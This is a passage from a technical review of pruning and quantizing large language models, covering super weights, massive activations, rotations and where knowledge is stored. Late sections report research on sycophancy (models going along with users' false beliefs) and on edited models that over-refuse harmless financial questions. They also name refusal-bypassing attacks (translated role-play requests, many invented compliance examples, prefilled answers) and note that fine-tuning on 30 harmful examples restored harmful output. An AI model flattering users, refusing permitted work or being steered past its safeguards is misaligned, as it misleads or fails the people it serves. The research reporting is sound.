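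The score measures how much removing a weight changes one matrix's output, but not how that change affects later layers, so a high score does not prove that the model needs the weight. A weight that produces a massive activation in Gemma 3 12B would score very high, yet the model's performance barely drops when Owen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero. This kind of mistake does little harm in pruning, since it only means keeping a few weights that could have been removed.

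### Random and selected removal

Random deletion does not protect the super weight. Deleting a random 1% of Llama-7B's weights, about 67 million, has a 1% chance of removing it, and deleting half of the weights has a 50% chance.

For a model with several critical weights, the odds depend on whether each one is needed or they can replace one another. The table assumes each weight is deleted independently.

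| Critical weights | 1% deleted at random | 50% deleted at random |
|---|---|---|
| One, as in Llama-7B | 1% | 50% |
| At least one of two | 2% | 75% |
| At least one of six | 6% | 98% |
| All of a group of four | 1 in 100 million | 6% |

The last row describes a model like Llama 3.2 1B, which keeps working as long as at least one of its four critical neurons remains. Such a model would look robust in almost any random pruning test.

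Small random deletions are therefore a poor way to look for fragility. If deleting 1% of the weights were otherwise harmless, Llama-7B would look robust in 99 runs out of 100 and collapse in the other. An experimenter who made three runs would have a 3% chance of seeing a collapse.

At 50% sparsity, random deletion does far more harm than Wanda even when it spares the super weight. On average, random deletion removes half of a matrix's total output error score, while Wanda removes only about 7% if the scores before squaring follow a bell curve. Pruning by importance therefore helps in two separate ways, by keeping the few weights the model cannot lose and by removing the weights that contribute least.

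### Small weights with large inputs

Magnitude pruning also keeps the super weight, which is among the largest in the model. It fails instead because it ignores the size of each weight's input. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with an output that has two inputs, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $w_1 = 0.01$, $x_1 = 100$, $w_2 = 0.1$ and $x_2 = 1$. Magnitude pruning deletes $w_1$, the smaller weight, and changes the output by 1. Deleting $w_2$ would have changed it by only 0.1.

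In image classifiers, where inputs are more alike in size, this mistake costs little. Sun and colleagues pruned two of them, ConvNeXt-B and DeiT-B, and found that Wanda had a clear advantage over magnitude pruning mainly at sparsities of 70–80%. In language models, with their outlier features, magnitude pruning can fail very early:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude, 10% removed | Magnitude, 20% removed | Wanda, 20% removed |
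|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 14.45 | about 9,000 | 10.07 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.59 | 127.76 | about 200,000 | 8.60 |

Both models can lose a fifth of their weights without measurable harm, but removing the fifth with the smallest magnitudes does harm them. The choice of weights also matters for BLOOM, a multilingual model family. Removing half the weights of its 7.1-billion-parameter version raised perplexity from 11.37 to about 2 million with magnitude pruning, but only to 13.55 with Wanda.

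Llama and Mistral models tolerate more magnitude pruning. Perplexity in Llama-7B rises about threefold at 50% sparsity. *LegoLM* (Bingham, 2026) reports that perplexity in Mistral-7B rose by 54.5% at 50% sparsity and by 127,429% at 70%, to more than 6,000.

Wanda needs very little data to identify the large inputs. Llama-7B pruned with Wanda had a perplexity of 7.26 using 128 sample texts. With only one text, its perplexity was 7.46 according to one of the paper's tables and 7.66 according to the main text. SparseGPT, which also estimates how the inputs correlate, did worse with one text, at 10.22. The large inputs evidently occur in much the same places regardless of the text, which fits the earlier finding that massive activations are nearly constant.

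### How unevenly importance is spread

Quantization studies give a second measure of this unevenness. They round most of the weights instead of deleting them, and leave a few unrounded. If importance were evenly spread, leaving 1% of the weights unrounded would prevent about 1% of the damage from rounding.

| Model and compression | Part kept exact | Perplexity: intact | All compressed | Part kept exact | Share of the rise in loss avoided |
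|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, eight shared values | 1% of the weights | 5.01 | about 13,000 | 5.72 | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit integers coded in 3.9 bits | Matrices with super weights | 5.47 | 22.10 | 5.56 | 99% |
| Llama 2 7B, 8-bit floating point coded in 3.9 bits | Matrices with super weights | 5.47 | 5.62 | 5.57 | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B, seed-based coding in 4 bits | One column | 5.47 | 5.85 | about 5.73 | 30% |

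The first row comes from Bingham, who replaced every weight of Mistral-7B with the nearest of eight values shared by the whole model. He then kept the 1% of weights that lay furthest from any of the eight, which at this coarse setting are the largest ones. A super weight rounded to the largest of the eight values probably shrinks to a few hundredths, so rounding nearly deletes it.

That may be why the model collapsed, but the experiment cannot show it, because the 1% of Mistral-7B's weights that were kept exact amounts to 72 million weights. When Bingham kept 3% exact instead, perplexity rose by 22% rather than 14%. Keeping 1% exact also worked at finer settings. With 128 shared values, replacing all the weights made Mistral-7B collapse, while the much smaller GPT-2 got only 23% worse. Keeping 1% exact brought both models to within 0.03% of their original perplexity.

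The next two rows come from *Float8@2bits*, which rounds weights to an 8-bit format and then stores them in fewer bits by giving common values shorter codes. Exempting a single down-projection leaves about 0.7% of the model's weights untouched, a share similar to Bingham's 1%. In the integer version, this exemption prevents nearly all of the damage. In Llama 2 13B, the usual threshold for detecting super weights missed a matrix that mattered, and perplexity stayed at 7.82. A lower threshold exempted more matrices and reduced perplexity to 4.96.

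The unprotected integer version of Llama 2 7B does better with fewer bits, with a perplexity of 22.10 at 3.9 bits per weight but 5.99 at 3 bits. This is probably because 8-bit integers stop at 127 steps. A smaller step gives ordinary weights more precision but lowers the largest value the format can hold, so the super weight gets cut off. The floating-point format covers a much wider range, so it hardly has this problem. At 2 bits, protecting super weights is no longer enough because the ordinary weights are too badly damaged. Another method, HQQ, leaves Llama 2 7B with a perplexity of about 7,500, and exempting the same matrices lowers it only to about 1,200.

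The last row shows that harm can also come from a critical weight's neighbours. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models*, studied a method that stores weights in blocks of eight and rebuilds each block from a short random seed. It reproduces the super weight itself well, but some of its size leaks into the near-zero weights in the same block. The massive activation then amplifies these small errors. The formula for the output error explains how. For a change $\Delta W$ to the whole matrix, and with the cross terms left out, the expected squared error is

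$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta W\,\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 \approx \sum_k \mathbb{E}[x_k^2]\;\lVert \Delta W_{:,k}\rVert^2,$$

so an error in column $k$ counts in proportion to the average square of input $k$. One column in Llama 2 7B causes 0.020 of the total rise in loss of 0.067. Ren and colleagues store four such columns exactly, at a cost of 0.00003 bits per weight.

They also found a way to locate super weights without running the model. In every model they examined, a few columns contain one weight that is at least 1,000 times the column's median. Searching for such weights recovered the published coordinates in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B. Size therefore helps identify super weights if one compares a weight with the others that share its input. Subramanian and colleagues had instead removed the two largest weights they found in five models, which had no effect.

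### Weight-adjusted gradients

A score based on the loss itself finds a different set of critical weights. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, multiply each weight by the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to it:

$$\mathrm{WAG}_i = -\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the weight. The score measures how fast the loss changes when the weight changes by a given percentage. If each weight grows by a small fraction $\varepsilon_i$, to $\theta_i(1+\varepsilon_i)$, the loss changes by

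$$\Delta \ell = -\sum_i \varepsilon_i\,\mathrm{WAG}_i + \text{higher-order terms}.$$

The team set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero in Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 12B, then tested the models on programming, arithmetic and common sense. In Llama 3.2 3B, deleting about 1,500 weights, or one in two million, brought accuracy close to zero on most of the tests. Deleting the same number of weights chosen by size alone or slope alone did far less harm. With 8,000 weights deleted, Qwen3-4B answered a question about a boy named Greg by repeating his name endlessly. When the 8,000 deleted weights were instead chosen by size or slope, it still solved the problem.

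This is strong evidence that importance is concentrated in a few weights, but not that all 1,500 are needed or that they include super weights. Most of the selected weights are in the last layers, whereas super weights are usually in early ones. The damaged model can also still write coherently. In one fluent answer, it split $20 among three siblings instead of four. The tests count only exact answers, so a model can score zero while its language is mostly intact.

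The same score helped more with quantization in one model than in another. Datta and colleagues stored most of a model in 4 bits and kept 5% or 10% of its weight groups in 16 bits. In Llama 3.2 3B, choosing those groups by the score instead of at random raised the average result on two programming tests from 29.2% to 35.2%. In Gemma 3 12B, the average rose only from 52.3% to 53.3%, which is within the variation between runs.

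### Where the one-weight estimate fails

Deleting a weight is a large change, corresponding to $\varepsilon_i = -1$. If the formula still held there, deletion would change the loss by exactly $\mathrm{WAG}_i$, and deleting the weights with the most negative scores should improve the model. When Datta and colleagues deleted those weights, the model collapsed just as it did without the highest-scoring weights, so deletion is far enough outside the formula's range that even the sign of the estimate is wrong.

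Such estimates may fail in the opposite way for super weights. Yu and colleagues found that multiplying Llama-7B's super weight by any factor from 0.5 to 3 hardly changes the model's accuracy, unlike deleting it. If the loss is equally flat in that range, its slope and curvature at the trained value are both small. A score built from them would miss the sharp rise in loss farther away and rate the super weight as unimportant.

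The output error of a single matrix avoids this problem because it is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formula for deleting one weight holds for any size of weight and input. This may be part of the reason why Wanda works so much better than scores based on the training loss. Sun and colleagues removed half of Llama-7B's weights using four such scores that earlier researchers had developed, mostly for BERT:

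| Score | Perplexity after pruning | After pruning and up to a day of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | 349 | 168 |
| SNIP | 231 | 102 |
| Platon | 125 | 102 |
| PINS | 89 | 72 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 6.28 |

SNIP ranks weights by the same product of weight and slope that Datta and colleagues use. That product can evidently identify a small set of weights that break a model, but it is bad at identifying which half of the weights the model can do without. Near the end of training, the slopes are close to zero on average, so their measured values depend heavily on which texts are used to measure them.

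Adding up the errors of separate deletions is a further approximation, even within one matrix. If a set $P$ of weights that feed channel $j$ goes at once, the output error is

$$\sum_t\Big(\sum_{k\in P} W_{jk}s_{t,k}\Big)^2 = \sum_{k\in P} E_{jk} + \sum_{\substack{k,l\in P\\ k\neq l}} W_{jk}W_{jl}\sum_t s_{t,k}s_{t,l}.$$

The last term vanishes if the inputs are uncorrelated. The true error is larger than the sum if the deleted products tend to have the same sign, and smaller if they tend to cancel. Across the whole network, the difference between the true error and the sum can be very large, as with the four critical neurons of Llama 3.2 1B that serve as backups for one another.

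All these estimates also assume that the weight becomes zero. Deleting a weight can at most remove its contribution, so deleting a small weight with a small input is always harmless. Corruption, in which a stored weight turns into some other number, can make the same weight huge. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.01 turns it into about 655. Hong and colleagues showed in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) that a single flipped bit can ruin an image classifier. A model can therefore be vulnerable to corruption in a vast number of its weights but to deletion in only a few. The effect of corruption also depends on how the model is stored. In Ren and colleagues' format, one corrupted seed alters a whole block of weights. They argue that this makes tampering easier to notice, but they did not test a way to detect it.

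### The same function in other coordinates

Whether a single weight is critical also depends on the coordinates in which the model is written down. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate the residual stream of a finished model without changing what the model computes. A rotation here is an orthogonal matrix $Q$, which preserves the length of every vector. The procedure has three steps:

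1. Move the learned gains of each RMSNorm into the matrices that follow it.
2. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, so that the stream holds $Q\mathbf{h}$ instead of $\mathbf{h}$.
3. Multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by $Q^\top$, which undoes the rotation.

RMSNorm does not get in the way. Without its gains, it only divides a vector by its root mean square, and rotation leaves that unchanged:

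$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Q\mathbf{h}) = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}).$$

The rotated model gives the same output for every text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The method would not work with a function such as DynamicTanh, which squashes each channel separately.

Ashkboos and colleagues use a randomised Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For 4,096 channels, each entry is $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096} = \pm 1/64$. A token with a massive activation of 2,500 in one channel and almost nothing elsewhere becomes a token with about $\pm 39$ in every channel:

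$$\frac{2{,}500}{\sqrt{4{,}096}} = \frac{2{,}500}{64} \approx 39.$$

Rotation doesn't change the vector's length, so its root mean square is still 39. After RMSNorm, the original vector has one channel at 64 and the rest near zero, while the rotated vector has about $\pm 1$ in every channel. Llama 2 7B has two massive activations, 2,557 and −1,507. After rotation and before RMSNorm, every channel has a magnitude of about 64 or 16, depending on whether the two contributions add or partly cancel.

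A change of axes can also create an outlier. A lemma in *FidelityQ* (2026) states that a Hadamard matrix turns a vector of $n$ ones into a vector with a single nonzero entry of size $\sqrt{n}$. Whether a vector has an outlier therefore depends on the axes used to describe it.

The practical purpose of rotation is quantization. In the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, it removes the obvious outliers from the activations that enter the feed-forward block. Rotation let Ashkboos and colleagues store all weights and activations of Llama 2 70B in 4 bits, without keeping any channel at higher precision. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests. SpinQuant, another 2024 method, learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random. *DenoiseRotator* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods as redistributing outlier values more evenly.

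The super weight spreads out in the same way. Rotating the stream multiplies the down-projection by $Q$ on its output side, which mixes the entries within each column. A super weight of size $w$ becomes 4,096 contributions of $\pm w/64$ to the entries of its column. Each accounts for 1/4,096 of the original output error, and the total for the column is unchanged. QuaRot also rotates the 11,008 units that enter the matrix, which spreads the super weight over all 45 million entries. Each entry receives less than 1/6,000 of it.

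The algebra gives a clear prediction for deleting single weights from a model with a rotated stream, though neither QuaRot nor DenoiseRotator includes this experiment. If the super weight dominates its column, deleting one entry of the rotated column removes 39 from one rotated channel. In the original coordinates, the massive activation falls from 2,500 to 2,499.4, and every other channel of that token shifts by about 0.6. The vector turns by less than one degree, so later layers receive almost the same constant.

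Randomly deleting 1% of the column in the original model has a 1% chance of removing the super weight. In the rotated model, the same deletion would turn the vector by about 6 degrees every time, and deleting half of the column would turn it by 45 degrees, so the model would fail gradually rather than suddenly.

### Rotating a model to make it easier to prune

Tolerance to pruning depends on the coordinates as well. Gu and colleagues use rotations for the opposite purpose, to concentrate importance in fewer weights before they prune. They divide the output error scores in each row or column by their sum, so that the shares $p_{ij}$ add up to one, and then adjust the rotation to minimise the entropy

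$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum p_{ij}\log p_{ij}.$$

Entropy is highest when all weights have equal scores and lowest when one weight accounts for the entire total. After 2,000 steps, the team prunes the model with an existing method. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2 at 50% sparsity.

| Model | Intact | Wanda | Wanda after rotation | SparseGPT | SparseGPT after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
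| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 9.86 | 7.82 | 9.57 | 7.60 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 5.80 | 4.73 | 5.99 | 4.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.85 | 8.61 | 7.93 | 8.46 | 7.60 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 | 5.22 | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.78 |

The rotated and original models compute the same function before pruning, but removing half of the weights harms the rotated model much less. The effect is even greater with magnitude pruning, where rotation lowers the perplexity of the pruned Qwen2.5 72B from 734 to 5.37. Most of the benefit comes early in the optimization. In Llama 3 8B, the first 100 steps reduced the entropy by 13% and the perplexity after SparseGPT pruning from 9.57 to 7.70.

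The comparison slightly favours the rotated models because they contain extra matrices that Gu and colleagues do not prune. Each layer has its own rotation, so the model needs an extra matrix between layers. In Llama 3 8B, these matrices add about 6.7% to the model's size.

They also state that rotation preserves the total importance of every matrix. This is exactly true when the rotation acts only on the outputs, as in the down-projection, but not when it acts on the inputs. For example, if a weight row is (1, 0), its first input has an average square of 1, and its second input is always zero, the scores add up to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both weights are about 0.71 and both inputs have an average square of 0.5, so the scores add up to 0.5. Rotation can therefore change a matrix's total score, so the gains in the table may not come from concentration alone.

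Rotation can protect a model against the loss or rounding of any one weight by spreading importance across the weights. It can also do the opposite and concentrate importance in fewer weights, which makes more weights dispensable but should make each of the others more critical.

### What stays critical after rotation

No rotation removes the model's dependence on the massive activation. It only changes how many numbers represent it. The original channel $k$ corresponds to a direction in the rotated stream, the vector $\mathbf{v} = Q\mathbf{e}_k$, where $\mathbf{e}_k$ has a one in channel $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Removing that direction from every token,

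$$\mathbf{h}' \leftarrow \mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}'),$$

has exactly the same effect as setting channel $k$ to zero in the original model. Likewise, undoing the super weight in a model with a rotated stream means changing all 4,096 entries of its column by the right amounts, and the model would then collapse just as before.

The intermediate unit that feeds the super weight also stays critical after rotation. SiLU and the multiplication that follows it act on each unit separately, so rotating the units before that point would change the model's function. QuaRot rotates them only afterwards, with an extra operation at runtime. In Llama 2 7B, unit 7,890 therefore still has its own row of 4,096 weights in the gate projection after the residual stream is rotated. Setting that row to zero would make the unit's output zero and remove the massive activation in the rotated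 model too.

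## What the damage shows about where knowledge is stored

A model that can lose half of its weights, but not one particular weight, invites conclusions about how it stores what it knows. Researchers have read the contrast in four ways:

- Knowledge is spread redundantly over many weights, so those that remain can stand in for those removed. Papers on pruning often take this for granted. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, for example, define pruning as the removal of "redundant weights".
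- A few units are the core of language ability. Qin and colleagues hold this view of the critical neurons they found in 21 models.
- The critical parts supply constants that other computations rely on, and they hold no facts. Sun, Chen and colleagues describe massive activations as "indispensable bias terms".
- The fragility is a by-product of architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks occur together because of incidental design choices, since training can suppress either one without making the model worse at predicting text.

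Some of these interpretations are compatible. A trained network can need a constant even if a different design would never have needed it, and redundancy among the ordinary weights would not be evidence about the critical ones.

### Whether the critical parts hold knowledge

A super weight is a single number, so it cannot hold much knowledge, yet removing it spoils predictions on every subject. A number stored in 16 bits can take at most 65,536 values, which is enough to pick one or two answers from a list. Llama-7B does not use even that much capacity, because the weight's exact value hardly matters.

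Qin and colleagues' three largest models scored zero on all seven benchmarks after the damage, and the team concluded that critical neurons "control core language processing functions". The zeros do show that all seven tasks depend on these neurons, but the scores would also fall to zero if the neurons only supplied a fixed quantity that every task needs.

In one example, they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and removed its three critical neurons one after another. "Paris" had a probability of 74% without the first neuron, 46% without the first two and 0.0005% without all three, when more than 30,000 other tokens ranked above it. These neurons are very unlikely to store this fact, because the search finds the same neurons in a given model whether the text is a news report or a biography, and in all five languages tested.

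Qin and colleagues attribute the collapse to an information bottleneck. The down-projection compresses a large vector into a smaller one, so damage there would destroy information that later layers need. A bottleneck does not explain why so few outputs are critical, since every layer compresses every token in the same way.

If a unit processes language, its value must depend on the text. Massive activations don't meet this condition, because replacing them with their averages over other texts does almost no harm. The same replacement would show whether the critical neurons of Qin and colleagues are also constants. They occur in the same places as massive activations, which suggests that many of them are.

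Models trained without massive activations provide further evidence that knowledge is not stored in those activations. The model with gated attention scored slightly higher on MMLU than the standard version, so attention sinks and their constants are not needed to hold the knowledge that MMLU measures.

### What a collapsed model can still do

A few models still show measurable knowledge after losing a critical part, as they might if the removal left stored knowledge in place. OLMo-7B keeps nearly three quarters of its margin above chance on science questions after losing two super weights, and Qwen3-30B-A3B still solves 42% of a set of school mathematics problems without its three super experts. The mathematics result is stronger evidence because the model has to write out an answer, while a multiple-choice score can also benefit from superficial cues, such as one option being a more natural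 phrase than the others.

OLMo-1B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, on the other hand, do little or no better than guessing on the same science questions. They may still store the answers but be unable to select them, because a model may need an intact attention mechanism to relate the question to the options.

Trying to repair a damaged model reveals more about where its knowledge is stored than scoring it does. In the *Superweight Surgery* experiment, training a single row of one matrix in OLMo-1B, with all other weights frozen, undid most of the damage from removing a super weight. So few weights could not have relearned everything the model knew, which means that most of what it uses to predict text must have survived in the frozen weights. However, the experiment measured only perplexity, which does not reliably detect missing facts.

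### What pruning removes first

Ordinary pruning damages recall of facts long before it damages the use of information in the prompt. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, designed a set of tests to separate the two abilities. They pruned six models with up to 33 billion parameters, mainly with SparseGPT, and gave them four kinds of task:

- Closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory.
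- Open-book questions, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer.
- Overriding questions, where the passage gives a made-up answer that contradicts what the model learned in training.
- Classification by an unknown rule. The prompt shows 32 lists of four whole numbers, each with its class, and the model has to classify a new list.

The classification tasks require almost no knowledge of the world because the researchers generated each rule at random. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value in four OPT and LLaMA models.

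| Task | Test | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | TriviaQA | 30% |
| Closed-book | WebQuestions | 40% |
| Open-book | TriviaQA with a passage | 50% |
| Open-book | Natural Questions | 60% |
| Overriding | DisentQA | 70% |
| Classification | Linear rule | 60% |
| Classification | Small neural network | 60% |
| Classification | Decision tree | 70% |

The classification results understate the damage because two of the three rules have only two classes, so a model can score 50% by guessing. If a model started at 80%, a 5% relative drop would take it to 76%, but it would have lost 13% of its margin above guessing. The question-answering tests don't have this problem because the model must write the exact answer, so the gap between closed-book and overriding questions is the best evidence of a real difference.

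Pruning even improved some scores, making OPT-30B 9.7% more accurate on the overriding questions. Jin and colleagues do not explain this, but a model may be more likely to give the false answer from the passage when its memory of the true one has weakened.

Chrysostomou and colleagues found a similar effect in summarisation. They removed half of the weights from models including Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, then had the pruned models summarise news articles, legal contracts and medical abstracts. The summaries contained less invented material than those from the unpruned models and shared more words with the source. Copying from the source lowers the risk of invention almost by definition, so the result is consistent with a shift from stored knowledge to context but does not establish that pruning had erased any knowledge.

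Jin and colleagues also compared OPT models that Meta had trained separately at different sizes on the same amount of text. Closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% between the 30-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, while open-book accuracy stayed within 5% even at 6.7 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model is 57% smaller than the 30-billion one, so this comparison cannot confirm that the decline starts at a 30% reduction. But it shows that closed-book accuracy falls before open-book accuracy in smaller models as well as pruned ones.

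The team conjectures that the number of weights needed to store facts grows with the number of independent facts, while a small set of weights can implement a general procedure for learning from examples. They did not test this directly. In LLaMA-13B, removing 60% of the feed-forward weights harmed fact recall more than removing 60% of the attention weights, by 14%. A feed-forward block has about twice as many weights as an attention block, so the experiment removed about twice as many feed-forward weights. This can't fully explain the result, because the same imbalance made no difference to the classification task.

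### Difficult examples

Average accuracy can also hide which examples a pruned model gets wrong. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2025) trained BERT and an older recurrent network on four text-classification datasets, with 30 random starts for each of eight pruning methods and five levels of sparsity. They then identified the examples on which the pruned models' majority answer differed from the unpruned models' majority answer.

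SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. On this test, the pruning method that best preserved accuracy overall changed BERT's majority answer on 5% of examples at 50% sparsity and on 28% at 99%. The affected examples tended to be longer and to use harder words. They came from both common and rare classes, so a shortage of training examples for a class does not explain the changes.

Tropeano and colleagues stress that accuracy falls much more on these examples than on the rest. Part of that difference follows from defining these examples as the ones where the answers changed. The finding about length and difficulty does not have this problem, but it comes from small models that the team trained for one task each and may not carry over to one-shot pruning of a large language model.

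### Removing memorised text

Researchers usually try to do as little damage as possible when they prune a model. Some instead remove weights chosen to eliminate one ability and keep the rest, which causes selective loss rather than a gradual decline or a collapse.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed passages that OLMo-2 7B had memorised word for word. Their method resembles Le Cun's saliency, in that it estimates how sharply the loss curves when part of a matrix changes. But the parts are directions that mix many weights, as in a rotated model. For each matrix $W$, the procedure has four steps:

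1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and record the inputs $\mathbf{a}$ to the matrix and the gradients $\mathbf{g}$ of the loss at its outputs.
2. Compute the averages $A = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^\top]$ and $G = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top]$. Let $\mathbf{v}_j$ be the eigenvectors of $A$, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, and $\mathbf{u}_i$ those of $G$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$.
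3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i^\top W\,\mathbf{v}_j.$$

4. Keep the pieces with the largest estimated curvature, $\lambda_i\mu_j$, until they make up 60% of the total, and delete the others.

Memorised text depends on directions of low curvature, although earlier work had linked memorisation to sharp curvature. The difference arises because curvature here is averaged over many texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 on a single text in 10,000 and zero on the others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of 1 on every text has an average a hundred times higher, yet deleting the first direction would destroy the model's memory of that one text.

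The team edited the gate and up-projections of three layers. The model had been able to continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word, and afterwards it could continue 3.4%. For famous quotations, which the team had not used to tune the method, the share fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on other text rose from 19.0 to 22.8. The damage to other abilities varied widely:

| Ability | Share of original score kept |
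|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The ranking is consistent with Jin's results on facts and context. It also separates setting out a solution from doing the arithmetic, which benchmarks often combine as "reasoning". In one problem about sheep, the edited model set out the solution exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Arithmetic may depend on memorised sums or on precise calculations that few other tasks use, and the experiment does not distinguish between these.

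Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by at most a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on the chief executives of companies.

Pruning may harm facts early because Wanda and SparseGPT average over a sample of text, often only 128 passages. A weight that matters for one obscure company will look dispensable if the sample never mentions the company. Removing it barely changes perplexity, so the loss becomes visible only when someone asks about that company.

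An image classifier provided an unusually clear example of memorisation hiding other knowledge. Merullo and colleagues trained it with random wrong labels on a tenth of its images, and it gave the memorised wrong label for 81.6% of those images. After the edit, it did so for 3.5%, and it gave the correct label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. The weights that support correct classification were already in the original model, although a test of that model would have suggested that it could not recognise those images.

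Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back some of the memories, as in earlier work on removing knowledge, and they do not claim to have erased them permanently. They also concede that the deleted directions may include sophisticated structure that few tasks use.

### Removing one behaviour

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model comply with harmful requests. They scored each weight on harmful answers and again on ordinary ones, multiplying the weight by the slope of the loss as Datta and colleagues did. A strongly negative score on harmful answers means that deleting the weight should make those answers less likely. They deleted the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, except those with large positive or negative scores on ordinary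 answers.

The deleted weights made up 0.0005–0.001% of each model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama 3.1 8B. Most general abilities survived, but instruction following declined the most. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under attacks that bypass a model's refusals. Under one attack that combined translated requests with a role-play instruction, the average harmfulness of Llama's answers fell from 0.238 to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under an attack with 256 invented examples of compliance, harmfulness fell only from 0.425 to 0.239.

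Datta and colleagues broke Llama 3.2 3B by deleting one weight in two million. Orgad and colleagues deleted at least ten times that share and did far less general damage, because they spared the weights that ordinary answers depend on. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor predictor of the kind of damage. As a control, Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of random weights of similar size, and neither harmful answers nor general ability changed.

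The damaged models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, though the researchers sometimes had to supply the start of the answer to get past a refusal. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the lost behaviour. Thirty examples are too few to teach a model about many kinds of harm, so most of the knowledge must have remained. However, some of the restored answers had the form of a harmful response without usable content.

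Training affects whether this separation exists. Models trained to refuse harmful requests could lose the behaviour with little loss of other abilities, whereas in most models without that training, the behaviour and other abilities declined together. In checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, the separation beyond refusal itself appeared once the developers began training the model to prefer acceptable answers over unacceptable ones.

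Factual recall did not separate from other abilities in the same way. When Orgad and colleagues targeted the weights that support answers to 1,000 trivia questions, the models lost their ability to write harmful answers roughly in step with their factual accuracy. From this test, the facts seem to share weights with general language ability. But the researchers searched for the weights behind all the trivia answers together, so individual facts could still depend on few weights.

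Removing weights that seem specific to one behavior can also impair a broader ability. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) removed a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's false belief. Sycophancy fell and scores on standard benchmarks changed little, but the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, which the benchmarks did not measure. Judged by the benchmarks alone, the weights would have seemed specific to sycophancy. The harmful-response weights could likewise support some benign ability that nobody has tested. Orgad and colleagues did find one side effect of this kind, which was that the models refused harmless questions about financial advice more often.

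### Why a necessary part need not store anything

A small equation shows how a part can be essential and empty. Suppose a network answers every question with

$$\mathbf{y} = c\,W\mathbf{x},$$

where $W$ contains a million learned numbers and $c$ is always 1. Setting $c$ to zero makes every answer fail, and deleting any one number in $W$ hardly matters. By the damage alone, $c$ would seem to be the seat of the network's knowledge, but all of that knowledge is in $W$.

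Attention sinks are a real example. *Contribution Weights* (2026) ranks tokens by importance and removes them in order. When the ranking is based on attention, the sinks come first and the model collapses at once, although the text's meaning lies in other tokens. Ranking by each token's contribution to the output removes meaningful tokens first, but it rates some sinks as unimportant. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, performance dropped early when the researchers removed the tokens ranked least important.

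Zero-ablation results are also hard to interpret, because a collapse in performance may come more from the later layers' response to an unfamiliar input than from the loss of anything the zeroed part contained.

Parts of a model that store knowledge are not necessarily critical either, because new knowledge can spread over many weights without making any of them critical. Subramanian and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-1B on science questions with a low-rank update, found the 1,000 positions where the update was largest, and trained again with the corresponding rows and columns frozen. Accuracy was 62.8% with freezing and 62.7% without it, so other positions can evidently learn the same task. However, the team did not delete the positions from a finished update, so the result does not show that a finished update would work without them.

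Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that the weights they found are necessary for harmful answers but not sufficient. A model that keeps only those weights cannot write anything. A deletion experiment identifies one component of a mechanism that also includes much of the surviving network.

### Unused, duplicated and rarely needed weights

The fact that a model survives pruning does not show that it stores knowledge redundantly. A weight can be dispensable for at least three reasons, which predict different damage:

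| Why the weight seems dispensable | Effect of removing it alone | Effect of removing many like it |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not use it | None | None |
| Other weights do the same work | Little | Small at first, then severe once no substitutes remain |
| Few texts need it | Little on average, but severe for those texts | A steady loss of rare abilities |

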